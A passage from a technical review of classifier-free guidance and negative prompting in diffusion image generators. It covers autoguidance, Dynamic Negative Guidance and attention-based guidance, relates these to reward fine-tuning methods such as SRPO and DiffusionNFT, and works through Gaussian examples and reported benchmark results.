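| DiT-XL/2, w = 4 | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, w = 10 | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, w = 15 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

Sadat and colleagues also compared the colours of 100 images from each method with those of 100 real photographs, and APG's colours were closer. This comparison is useful because lower saturation isn't better in itself. APG makes all three changes at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from shrinking the parallel part. It also doesn't show that high weights are a good choice, since EDM2-S reached an FID of 2.23 with plain CFG at w = 1.4 in another group's test, far better than APG's 6.49 at w = 4. APG mainly helps people who need a high weight for other reasons, such as making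 images follow their prompts.

Later work confirms that the parallel part matters. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) used a sampler with a weaker model in place of the empty prompt, and measured the parallel part at 50–60% of the length of the guidance step. Images became oversaturated above a guidance weight of about 2, and removing the parallel part raised this limit to between 2.5 and 3. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025), which guides coarse structure and fine detail separately, found that adding APG's projection to its method still made colours more realistic.

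### Guidance at only some noise levels

CFG normally uses the same weight at every step. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, found that guidance harms results at high noise levels, helps at middle ones and makes little difference at low ones. At high noise levels, where the sampler determines the composition, guidance pushes all images for a prompt towards a few templates. In a one-dimensional example with exact predictions, guidance at w = 6 produced almost no samples from one of the two clusters in the data. Turning guidance off at high noise levels restored the missing samples.

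They therefore set w to 1 outside a middle interval. Applying guidance at only 6 of 32 steps lowered the best FID of EDM2-XXL, the largest model in their tests, from 1.81 to 1.40. The best weight rose from 1.2 to 2.0, presumably because guidance no longer did damage at the other steps. Most of the gain came from recall, while precision, the share of generated images that look like real ones, hardly changed.

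The best interval depends on the quality metric. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the network used to compute FID with the newer DINOv2, the best interval for EDM2-XXL moved to higher noise levels, from 0.19–1.61 to 0.60–5.00. Their evidence for Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, is mainly sample images, which were more varied in composition and less oversaturated than images from ordinary CFG.

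### Guidance by a weaker copy of the model

If guidance works partly by moving away from a worse model's mistakes, the worse model can receive the prompt too. In a method they call autoguidance, Karras and colleagues replaced the prediction for the empty prompt with one from a smaller, less trained version of the same generator, given the same prompt. Autoguidance moves the sample further from the weaker model's prediction only where the two models disagree.

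The table gives FID on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, with the best settings for each method.

| Generator | No guidance | CFG | CFG in a limited interval | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |

For EDM2-S, the guiding model was one size smaller and was trained a sixteenth as much, which added 3.6% to the training compute. Reducing the guiding model's training mattered more than reducing its size. A full-size guiding model with less training gave an FID of 1.51, while a smaller one with full training gave 2.13. Autoguidance also works without any label or prompt, lowering EDM2-S's FID from 11.67 to 3.86. CFG can't be used there because it compares predictions made with and without a label or prompt.

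The two models must have the same kind of fault. To test this, Karras and colleagues damaged EDM2-S by randomly switching off 5% of its activations, a technique called dropout, which raised its FID to 4.98. Guiding it with a copy that had 10% dropout brought FID back to 2.55, about its original value. But when one copy had dropout and the other received noisier inputs, guidance didn't help.

This requirement makes autoguidance hard to use with published image generators, which rarely come with an early, smaller version. Developers may also change the training data between stages, so an early version could have different faults. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) tries to avoid the second model by turning on dropout in the generator to get the weaker prediction. The method assumes dropout exaggerates the mistakes the generator already makes. Karras and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because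 artificially damaged copies didn't work as guides for their undamaged generator.

### When a negative prompt takes effect

A negative prompt names something specific, so its effect depends on whether that thing is in the image yet. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 denoising steps, using the network's attention maps, which show the parts of the image that each word affects.

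Attention for the word "glasses" reached the woman's face within the first four sampling steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was the negative prompt. The predictions from the two prompts interact only when the sampler subtracts one from the other, so the negative prompt can't act on the face until the ordinary prompt has produced one. Over ten pairs of prompts, negative nouns had their strongest effect around step 5, while the effect of negative adjectives levelled off at about step 10.

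Using a negative prompt too early can create the object it names. In one example, a picture that had no glasses under ordinary sampling gained them when "glasses" was used as a negative prompt for only the first three steps. Ban and colleagues explain that subtracting a faint glasses-shaped pattern from a plain background also leaves a glasses-shaped pattern, which leads the network to predict glasses. The negative prompt cancels this prediction while it stays on, but once it is switched off the network keeps predicting glasses, because its predictions at consecutive steps are nearly identical, with cosine similarities of up to 0.995. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses the effect deliberately, adding negative prompts during generation to steer images away from conventional versions of a subject.

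Ban and colleagues then tried using negative prompts only from step 5 to step 15 to remove objects from images generated with captions from six datasets. In GPT-4V's evaluation, this removed the object in 54% of cases, compared with 63% when the negative prompt was used at every step. (The caption of their results table swaps these figures, but the ratio they report, 85%, fits only this reading.) The rest of the picture changed less, however. The image from the shorter interval was rated closer to the original in 83% of comparisons by GPT-4V and 88% by human judges. Negative prompts introduced after step 11 removed nothing.

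### Scaling the push by the chance that it is needed

Koulischer and colleagues argue that a constant weight is wrong in principle for a negative prompt. A push towards a description should be strong when the image is far from it, whereas a push away should be strong when the image is close and disappear when the unwanted feature is absent. Negative prompting reverses the direction of the push, but the push is still strong when the image is far from the description, so it can strongly affect images that have nothing to do with the negative prompt.

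Their method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, starts from a different density:

p(x) (1 − p(c−|x))

This keeps images in proportion to the probability that they lack the unwanted feature. It always exists, because the second factor is never greater than 1. Its score is

∇log p(x) − [ p(c−|x) / (1 − p(c−|x)) ] ∇log p(c−|x)

The second gradient equals ∇log p(x|c−) − ∇log p(x), the difference that CFG already uses. The fraction in brackets replaces the constant weight. It is about 0.01 when the unwanted feature is 1% likely to be present, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%.

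The sampler has to estimate this chance during sampling. It starts with a low guess and, at each step, makes two predictions of the next noisy image, one with the unwanted description and one without it. If the actual next image is closer to the prediction with the unwanted description, the estimate rises; otherwise it falls. These predictions come from the two network runs that guidance needs anyway, so the estimate adds little computation. It needs some tuning, including lower and upper limits.

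In a one-dimensional test with exact probabilities, Dynamic Negative Guidance removed an unwanted cluster and reproduced the others correctly, while ordinary negative prompting failed completely. Koulischer and colleagues caution that the failure may be less severe for images, which have many more dimensions.

They also removed single classes from CIFAR10, a set of small labelled pictures, by guiding a general model away from one trained only on the unwanted class. For all four classes they reported, at settings where few unwanted images remained, their method had better FID and balanced the other classes more evenly than negative prompting or Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method with a variable weight.

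The evidence for text prompts is more limited. Koulischer and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2 with five prompts, such as "English breakfast", and compared a related negative prompt ("egg") with an unrelated one (a view of a skyline). Dynamic Negative Guidance and ordinary negative prompting both changed the image when the negative prompt was related. When it was unrelated, Dynamic Negative Guidance barely changed the image, while ordinary negative prompting altered details such as a teacup. The researchers measured these changes by CLIP similarity to the unguided image and did not use a detector to check whether the eggs had been removed.

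### Guidance inside the attention layers

Some generators make an image in one to eight large steps, and CFG breaks down in them. After one large step, the predictions for the two prompts can be entirely different pictures, and extrapolating from one past the other produces severe artifacts. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, instead compare the prompts inside the network, in the layers where text influences the image. If Z+ and Z− are the outputs of such a layer for the two prompts, their method first extrapolates:

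Z' = Z+ + φ (Z+ − Z−)

It then limits the size of Z', measured as the sum of absolute values. At each position in the image, if the ratio of the size of Z' to that of Z+ exceeds a limit, the method shrinks Z' to meet the limit. With a limit of 2, a vector four times as large as Z+ shrinks by half. Finally, the method mixes the result with Z+, which keeps it close to values that the later layers can handle. An earlier method subtracted the unwanted output without these safeguards and produced broken images in FLUX-Schnell, a four-step generator.

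Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested seven generators with the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry" and captions from a standard collection of photographs. FID and ImageReward improved for all seven. For FLUX-Schnell, FID fell from 25.47 to 24.46 and ImageReward rose from 1.03 to 1.10. For FLUX.1-dev, which takes 25 steps but doesn't support ordinary CFG, FID fell from 31.04 to 28.11 and ImageReward rose from 1.07 to 1.17.

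The benefit was less consistent in generators that already used CFG. Adding the method lowered FID from 23.25 to 20.90 for Stable Diffusion XL but raised it from 25.07 to 25.42 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. ImageReward rose in both cases, though this reward model has biases. The measurements all use one general negative prompt about image quality, so they don't show how reliably the method removes a particular object. The evidence for object removal is a set of sample images in which the method suppresses things such as glasses or a tiger.

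## Where the relative reward and guidance agree and differ

SRPO and guidance with a negative prompt both contrast two descriptions, SRPO while training a generator and guidance while sampling from a generator. Under ideal conditions, they have the same target distribution.

### The ratio they share

Suppose the reward measures how much more strongly an image x suggests the wanted description c+ than the unwanted one c−:

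r(x) = log p(c+|x) − log p(c−|x)

By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) = p(x|c) p(c)/p(x). The subtraction cancels p(x), and p(c+) and p(c−) don't depend on the image, so

r(x) = log [ p(x|c+) / p(x|c−) ] + constant

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty of weight β has the tilted distribution as its optimum. With s = 1/β, this is

p_opt(x) ∝ p_ref(x) [ p(x|c+) / p(x|c−) ]^s

Guidance with weight w is meant to sample from

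p(x|c−) [ p(x|c+) / p(x|c−) ]^w = p(x|c+) [ p(x|c+) / p(x|c−) ]^(w−1)

Both formulas multiply a starting distribution by a power of the same ratio. If the reference model is the generator with the wanted prompt, so that p_ref = p(x|c+), the two formulas are identical when s = w − 1. For example, guidance at w = 3 has the same target distribution as fine-tuning with β = 0.5.

*Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) proves a version of this for ordinary CFG, which uses the empty prompt. Luo trained single-pass image generators with a diffusion model as the reference. When the reward is log p(x|c) − log p(x), summed over all noise levels, the training gradient is the same as for imitating the diffusion model under CFG with a weight of 1 + 1/β. Luo concludes that CFG secretly performs reinforcement learning from human feedback. The comparison with reinforcement learning is mathematically sound, but the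 reward comes from the diffusion model's own densities, not from human feedback.

### Two Gaussian examples

Let an image be a single number x, and let N(m, v) be the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The reference distribution is N(0, 1), the wanted description gives N(1, 1), and the unwanted one gives N(−1, 1). The log ratio is

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

Multiplying the reference density by e^(2sx) gives N(2s, 1). Guidance starts from the unwanted distribution, which has mean −1, and its target is N(2w − 1, 1). In both cases, greater strength moves the distribution to the right without changing its spread. With exact scores, the guided sampler reaches its target here because noise widens both distributions equally.

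Now let the unwanted distribution be narrower, N(−1, 0.25). Up to a constant, the log ratio becomes

−(x − 1)²/2 + 2(x + 1)² = 1.5x² + 5x + 1.5

The tilted distribution then has mean 5s/(1 − 3s) and variance 1/(1 − 3s). The table also gives the mean of guidance's target at w = 1 + s. The last column describes training without a KL penalty, explained below.

| Strength s | Mean with KL penalty | Variance with KL penalty | Mean of guidance's target | Mean without KL penalty |
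|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 2.43 |
| 1/3 | no distribution | no distribution | no distribution | 2.86 |

At s = 0.3 the mean is 15, although the wanted description puts nearly all of its probability between −2 and 4. When s is 1/3 or more (β of 3 or less), the density grows without limit away from zero and can't be normalised.

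This is a case of over-penalising. The unwanted density falls off much faster than the wanted one, so far from both centres the ratio of wanted to unwanted density is enormous even though both are almost zero. A point can therefore have a high reward because it is so improbable under the unwanted description, even if it is also very improbable under the wanted one. This happens even on the side of the unwanted centre away from the wanted one. By the formula above, x = −5 has a reward of 14, while x = 1, the centre of the wanted distribution, has a reward of 8.

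A weaker penalty solves the problem. If the unwanted term has a quarter of the wanted term's weight, the log ratio is 2x again, and the optimum exists at every strength. SRPO scales its two rewards separately, which allows the same kind of correction.

### Training without a KL penalty

SRPO has no KL penalty, so its outcome depends on when training stops. For example, suppose a generator outputs θ + z, where z is standard normal noise and θ is the only trained weight. θ changes continuously by gradient ascent on the average reward for a training time T, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps.

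In the first example θ grows at a constant rate of 2, so the output after time T is N(2T, 1). This is also the optimum with a KL penalty at s = T, so stopping early has the same effect as the penalty. In the second example θ grows at a rate of 3θ + 5 and reaches (5/3)(e^(3T) − 1). The last column of the table gives this value at T = s. θ grows smoothly past T = 1/3 but never converges, and the mean is about 32 at T = 1.

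A guided sampler also gives a finite result when its target distribution doesn't exist, because it follows a fixed path from noise to image. In the second example at w = 2, solving the deterministic sampler's equation gives a mean of about 5.8 and a variance of 4. So usable images don't show that a method's formula defines a distribution.

### When a similarity is a log ratio

The derivation above assumed a reward made of log probabilities, but SRPO's relative reward is a difference between two similarities, f(x) · (C1 − C2). Its magnitude can't exceed the length of C1 − C2, so the tilted distribution always exists. If the two descriptions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, that length is 0.32 and the reward lies between −0.32 and 0.32. With β = 1, the tilt can then change the relative probability of two images by a factor of at most e^0.64, or about 1.9.

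For plain CLIP, a similarity can also be an estimate of a log ratio. CLIP learns by matching each image in a batch with its own caption and telling it apart from the other captions. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, show that ideal training leads to

p(x|c) / p(x) = exp( a f(x) · C ) / Z(c)

where a is a learned scale and Z(c) depends only on the caption. Taking logs for two captions and subtracting gives

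a f(x) · (C1 − C2) = log [ p(x|c+) / p(x|c−) ] + constant

In trained CLIP models, a is almost 100, so a relative reward of 0.1 corresponds to a log ratio of about 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. Fine-tuning on the unscaled reward raises the ratio to the power 1/(100β), so it applies the full ratio when β = 0.01.

*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) describes the same optimum for this kind of training. Stuart and Wolf (2026) prove in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that two separate encoders with a learned scale, as in CLIP, can approximate any joint distribution of images and texts, so CLIP's design doesn't prevent it from approaching this optimum. Their proof doesn't account for the limits of data and training, so it doesn't show how accurate an actual CLIP model is.

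Uchiyama and colleagues used the estimated ratio for a prompt such as "A photo of pets" to give relevant images more weight when training a new CLIP model. At the same stages of training, accuracy on a pet dataset was 2 to 8 percentage points higher than without the weights. To avoid numerical overflow, they reduced a from almost 100 to 10, which amounts to using about the tenth root of the ratio. The experiment suggests that CLIP ranks images usefully but doesn't test whether the ratios are the right size. The ratios also compare kinds of images in CLIP's training data, which can differ from the images a particular generator makes.

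HPSv2.1, the reward model in SRPO's main experiment, is further from a density ratio than CLIP is. It learned from people's choices, so the difference between two of its rewards estimates how changing the description would shift their preferences. Shen and colleagues saw only limited gains with plain CLIP, the reward model that best fits the density interpretation, so SRPO's success probably doesn't depend on that interpretation.

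### How apt is "analogous"?

Shen and colleagues use the word "analogous" only for the guidance-like reward, r_k, and not for the plain difference. If CLIP's similarities are exact log ratios, then

a r_k(x) = log [ p(x|c+)^k p(x|c−)^(1−k) / p(x) ] + constant

If the reference model generates images in general, so that p_ref = p(x), and β = 1/a, the tilt cancels p(x) and leaves

p(x|c+)^k p(x|c−)^(1−k)

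Under some conditions, the relative reward has exactly the same target as classifier-free guidance with a negative prompt at w = k.

SRPO doesn't meet these conditions. It uses a preference model and no KL penalty, and the generator it fine-tunes already receives the user's prompt. Even with exact log ratios and a KL penalty, the prompt would count an extra time, through the factor p(x|c)/p(x). The formula is fairly described as "analogous" to guidance, but SRPO's generator may not make the same images that guidance would.

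The word also covers a difference in where the extrapolation happens. SRPO extrapolates between text vectors inside the reward model. Because the reward is linear in the text vector, this has the same effect as extrapolating between the gradients of the two rewards:

∇r_k = (1 − k) ∇r_2 + k ∇r_1

Guidance combines the generator's two scores in the same way. This differs from giving the generator an extrapolated text vector, because each score can have a complicated dependence on the prompt.

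### The correction at each denoising step

A reward applies to finished images, but a diffusion model needs a score at every noise level. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, describe how KL-penalised fine-tuning should change that score. At timestep t, the optimum is

reference score + (1/β) ∇V_t(x_t)

The value V_t(x_t) summarises the rewards of the finished images x_0 that the noisy image x_t could become. For an exponential tilt, it is β times the log of the average of exp(r(x_0)/β) over those images.

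Guidance has the same additive form as the relative reward, adding w − 1 times the score for c+ minus the score for c− to the score for c+. This corresponds to raising the ratio of the two densities to the power w − 1, but guidance does so after noise has blurred them, so it misses its intended density. Near the end of sampling there is little blur, and the corrections from guidance and the relative reward nearly agree. At noisier steps they can differ greatly.

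Fine-tuning has the right target at every step, but it can only estimate the gradient of V_t. Lee and colleagues show that ReFL, DRaFT and GRPO all train the generator towards the reference score plus an estimate of this gradient. Methods that differentiate the reward of a blurry one-step prediction have little random error but a strong bias at noisy steps. Policy gradients are unbiased but have more random error at late steps. In a two-dimensional test where the true gradient was known, subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, made the policy-gradient estimates more accurate without extra computation.

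Lee and colleagues also redesigned several methods. For differentiable rewards, they took the gradient at the finished image instead of the blurry prediction and gave noisy steps more weight in training. The reward rose faster, and the trade-off between reward and drift remained competitive. A redesigned policy-gradient method reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for its baseline.

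Lee and colleagues don't analyse SRPO, but Direct-Align works much like their first redesign, since it also takes reward gradients near the finished image and trains on early steps. With the relative reward, this approach adds a guidance-like contrast to the generator's own score. Unlike SRPO, the redesigns also pull the generator towards the reference model, but they still don't eliminate reward hacking, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

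### Guidance as policy improvement

Guidance can also replace part of reinforcement learning. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, show this for simulated robots whose actions come from a diffusion model. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The advantage A of an action is how much more future reward it brings than the policy's average action in that situation. Frans and colleagues reweight a reference policy:

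new policy ∝ reference policy × f(A)

The new policy provably earns at least as much reward on average as the reference, provided that the weighting function f is bounded, never negative and never decreasing in the advantage A. The proof relies mainly on an inequality due to Chebyshev, which implies that two quantities that both rise with A can't be negatively correlated. Giving more weight to actions with a high advantage therefore can't lower the average value of the chosen action. A standard theorem extends this from single decisions to whole sequences of actions. With f(A) = exp(A/β), the new policy is the KL-penalised optimum.

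Frans and colleagues sample from such a policy by labelling recorded actions as good or bad and training one network to predict actions with and without the label. Guidance towards "good" corresponds to the reference policy multiplied by f(A)^w. A developer can choose the strength w after training, whereas methods that build the penalty into training need a new run for each strength.

CFGRL was tested on 17 robot tasks, with actions labelled by the sign of their estimated advantage. It had or tied for the best average success rate on 13 of them. On one manipulation task it succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 15.6% for a diffusion policy trained with weighted examples. It did worse than other methods on some navigation tasks, including one where it reached 75.0% and two other methods reached 98.3%.

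In a second experiment, guidance strengthened a goal's influence on a policy that imitated recorded behaviour. With a guidance weight of w = 3 and no learned estimate of future reward, success rose from 13% to 37% on a task with camera images and from 4% to 30% in a large maze. Success fell slightly on a few tasks, and on some it declined when w was too large. Frans and colleagues suspect that the policy had moved too far from its data.

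The theorem doesn't explain all of the gains in the first experiment. Because f is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones, f^w is the same for every positive w, so the guidance strength w shouldn't matter. Frans and colleagues note that changing w still improved performance, possibly because of guidance's sampling error. In Chidambaram and colleagues' example, which had the same structure, guidance pushed samples away from the other class even though the intended density stayed the same. For robots, the same effect could favour actions far from the bad ones.

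For images, one can treat the prompt as the situation and the image as the action. The theorem implies that the ideal tilt can't lower the average relative reward. But the theorem applies equally to a flawed reward, so it doesn't protect against reward hacking. It also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling. Frans and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

### Errors, cost and control

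| | SRPO | Guidance with a negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the contrast | Two rewards from one reward model | Two predictions from one generator |
| Errors it can magnify | The reward model's | The generator's |
| Extra cost | 5.3 GPU-hours of training in the main experiment | One more network run per denoising step |
| How long it lasts | Permanent change to the weights | One image |
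| Changing the descriptions | Requires new training | Possible for every image |

Extrapolation magnifies any difference between the two descriptions, including mistaken ones. If a generator wrongly associates the wanted description with a blue tint, guidance strengthens the tint. SRPO doesn't depend on that association, but if HPSv2.1 scores the tint higher under the wanted description than under the unwanted one, training adds the tint to the generator's images.

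Differentiating a separate reward model can also lead to reward hacking. Frans and colleagues cite a similar risk as one reason to use guidance instead of a learned predictor's gradient. Guidance compares two predictions that the generator learned from data, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. However, guidance can still push a sample into regions where both predictions are poor.

The two methods also differ in how errors accumulate. Guidance can repeat an error over the steps of one image, but it leaves the generator unchanged for the next. In SRPO, an error that points the same way in every update builds up in the weights and affects later images, including those for which the user didn't want the contrast. For example, a generator trained away from "CG Render" may be worse at computer-generated styles when someone asks for them.

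Training uses less total compute than guidance if people make enough images. Suppose an image takes 10 GPU-seconds without guidance and 20 with it. Skipping guidance would then save 10 GPU-seconds per image, which would offset SRPO's 5.3 GPU-hours of training (about 19,000 GPU-seconds) after roughly 1,900 images. This ignores the search for good control words and settings, which probably takes more compute than one training run.

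### Adjusting the strength after training

Users can regain some control over a fine-tuned generator by keeping the original one. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, run both models at each denoising step and combine their predictions:

(1 − v) × original prediction + v × fine-tuned prediction

At v = 0 this is the original model, at v = 1 the fine-tuned one, and above 1 it extrapolates past the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning reached the KL-penalised optimum, the corresponding density is

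p_ref(x)^(1−v) [ p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) ]^v = p_ref(x) exp( v r(x)/β )

up to a constant. Changing v therefore has the same effect on the target as changing the KL weight from β to β/v. Jin and colleagues checked this with a one-dimensional mixture of two normal distributions, and the samples closely matched the predicted curves.

They then tested the method on image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which GRPO had trained to write legible text in images:

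| Mixing weight v | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.3% | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5% | 5.28 |
| 1 | 88.6% | 5.20 |
| 2.8 | 93.0% | 5.00 |

A user can trade text accuracy against appearance without retraining. But increasing the strength v doesn't always increase the trained property. For a generator trained to make images that are hard to compress, the measured ratio rose from 1.35 at v = 1 to 1.43 at v = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at v = 3.

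Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits CFG's sampling error and that GRPO's optimum doesn't have the assumed form. Mixing should also be possible for SRPO, since both FLUX.1-dev and the fine-tuned version are public, but v wouldn't correspond to a change in β because SRPO has no KL penalty. In the first Gaussian example, changing v would have the same effect as stopping training earlier or later. Mixing also brings back the second network run at each step, and it changes the strength of the contrast but not the descriptions.

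### Using guidance and a reward together

Developers often sample from a fine-tuned generator with guidance, so the choice of reference model matters. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, compare a KL penalty measured from a guided generator with one measured from the same generator without guidance. Let p_g and p_1 be the two distributions. Then

E_p[r] − β KL(p ‖ p_g) = E_p[ r + β log(p_g/p_1) ] − β KL(p ‖ p_1)

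Using a guided reference is therefore equivalent to using an ordinary one and adding a reward for images that guidance makes more likely. Cao and colleagues argue that this helps when the main reward doesn't measure visual quality. In practice, they penalise the squared difference between the two models' guided predictions rather than this divergence, so the identity explains their choice of reference but not the exact effect of their penalty.

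Guidance can also prepare a model for fine-tuning. In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) weight the guidance by a reward that can change after training. They use it with models that generate an output piece by piece, and apply it to designing molecules. Training the model to imitate its own guided outputs gave ordinary reinforcement learning a better starting point and made it converge significantly faster.

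Another approach tries to sample from the tilted distribution without fine-tuning. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) starts from the same KL-penalised optimum but weights samples during generation to correct for the sampling error in ordinary guidance, where the distribution that the sampler follows differs from the intended one.

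## Training on rejected samples in place of guidance

SRPO and negative prompts both require a text description of what to avoid. A developer can instead score the generator's own images with a reward and train the generator away from the worst ones. The negative examples then show whatever the generator currently does badly, such as omitting an object for one prompt or drawing a malformed hand for another, and they change as the generator improves.

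SRPO's subtraction can cancel a shared bias of the reward model, but contrasting high-reward images with low-reward ones removes only what the two groups have in common. If HPSv2.1 overrates saturated colour, the high-reward images will be more saturated, and training on the contrast will add saturation. Ranking the images by SRPO's relative reward might reduce this problem, and it is possible because the training uses only a number for each image.

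### Splitting the samples by reward

The clearest example is DiffusionNFT, short for Diffusion Negative-aware FineTuning, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, developed at NVIDIA, Tsinghua University and Stanford. The generator makes 24 images for each prompt, and the code converts each image's reward R into a number g between 0 and 1:

g = ½ + ½ clip( (R − mean of the group) / Z, −1, 1 )

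Here "clip" limits values to the range from −1 to 1, and Z is a scale such as the standard deviation of rewards across all prompts. An image with an average reward for its prompt has g = 0.5.

The method treats g as the probability that an image is good. Weighting the generator's images by g gives a "good" distribution, and weighting them by 1 − g gives a "bad" one. The generator's distribution is a mixture of the two, and it remains a mixture after noise is added to all three.

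Let a be the probability that a noisy image x_t came from a good image. The best velocity prediction for x_t is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind it, so the old generator's prediction is

v_old = a v_good + (1 − a) v_bad

Rearranging gives

a (v_good − v_old) = (1 − a) (v_old − v_bad) = Δ

The step from the old prediction to the good one therefore has the same direction as the step from the bad prediction to the old one. For example, if v_good = 3, v_bad = −1 and a = 0.25, then v_old = 0, and a(v_good − v_old) and (1 − a)(v_old − v_bad) both equal 0.75. Bad images carry information about the same direction as good ones, and fine-tuning on good images alone would waste that information.

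The identity also gives

v_good = v_old + [ (1 − a)/a ] (v_old − v_bad)

The fraction is the odds that the noisy image is bad. Koulischer and colleagues' Dynamic Negative Guidance uses the same weight, but for an unwanted description instead of low reward. With exact predictions, guiding away from the bad images with this weight would reproduce the distribution of good images at every noise level, whereas CFG's constant weight generally doesn't reproduce the distribution it targets.

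### Two implicit models in one network

DiffusionNFT doesn't train separate good and bad models. It trains one network, v_θ, and defines two others from it:

v_pos = (1 − β) v_old + β v_θ
v_neg = (1 + β) v_old − β v_θ

β is a positive setting, unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. If v_θ moves away from v_old by some amount, v_pos moves β times as far in the same direction and v_neg moves equally far in the opposite direction.

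To train the network, the code adds noise to each finished image and calculates the true velocity v. The loss is

g ‖v_pos − v‖² + (1 − g) ‖v_neg − v‖²

DiffusionNFT mainly trains v_pos to fit good images and v_neg to fit bad ones. Fitting v_neg to a bad image pushes v_θ in the opposite direction, so the loss is signed.

The example above shows where training ends up. With β = 1, the positive term alone is smallest when v_θ = 3, the good prediction. The negative term alone is smallest when v_θ = 1, the mirror image of the bad prediction. The two terms have weights of 0.25 and 0.75 at this noisy image, so the optimum is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Zheng and colleagues prove the general result:

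v_θ = v_old + (2/β) Δ

This has the form of guidance with strength 2/β, but the correction is in the network's weights, so the sampler runs the network once per step and has no second prediction to subtract.

Since Δ also equals a(1 − a)(v_good − v_bad), the correction is largest when a noisy image is equally likely to be good or bad, and zero when it is certain to be one or the other. At a = 0.5, the optimum for β = 1 is exactly the good prediction, but the optimum for β = 0.1 overshoots it, lying ten times as far from the old prediction. Zheng and colleagues used both values, choosing the smaller one to raise rewards faster.

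Training repeats this procedure many times while v_old slowly follows v_θ. Copying the new weights into v_old after every round gave fast early progress but then made training unstable, while keeping 90% of the old weights each time made training slow. The best compromise was to start with nearly full copying and gradually increase the share of old weights, up to half for most rewards.

The loss needs only finished images and their rewards, so DiffusionNFT can collect images with any sampler, whereas Flow-GRPO has to use a random one and store every denoising step. A deterministic sampler gave better results, especially with PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise.

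### What DiffusionNFT achieved

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose GenEval score drops from 0.63 to 0.24 without classifier-free guidance (CFG). They started without CFG and used the GenEval score as the reward. The score reached 0.98 within about 1,000 steps. Flow-GRPO, which used CFG, had taken more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95.

| Generator | Steps | CFG | GenEval | Text accuracy | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
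|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | No | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.204 | −0.58 |
| Before fine-tuning | – | Yes | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.279 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | over 5,000 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.274 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 4,000 | No | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.248 | 0.74 |
| DiffusionNFT on GenEval | 1,000 | No | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.251 | 0.68 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 1,700 | No | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.331 | 1.49 |

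The fairest comparison is with the Flow-GRPO run that also started without CFG, which reached 0.97. DiffusionNFT's main advantage is therefore speed, not final accuracy. Across four tasks, it was 3 to 25 times faster in running time. When the reward was text-rendering accuracy, DiffusionNFT reached 0.97 in 150 steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.96 in 1,000.

Training on GenEval alone replaced only part of what CFG does. The resulting generator counted and placed objects almost perfectly, but its text accuracy, HPSv2.1 reward and ImageReward score were lower than those of the original generator with CFG. After training on GenEval, text accuracy, PickScore, CLIP and HPSv2.1 in turn, the generator beat the original with CFG on all eight measures, including three that the training had not used. Those three are learned models of image quality, however, and can share the biases of the training rewards.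 Zheng and colleagues don't report human ratings.

They also removed the negative term from the loss, so the generator learned only from its good images. Rewards collapsed almost instantly. They note that for language models, by contrast, training on good samples alone remains a strong baseline.

The theory doesn't predict the collapse, because the good distribution always has a higher average reward than the old one. A plausible explanation is that generated images contain small errors, such as sampler artifacts, and a generator that trains on its own images learns these errors and makes them worse. With both terms, an image's net weight is g − (1 − g), which averages about zero over the group, so errors that good and bad images share largely cancel. If this is right, the negative term does remove a shared bias, but the bias comes from the generator rather than the reward model.

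### Training a model to guide away from

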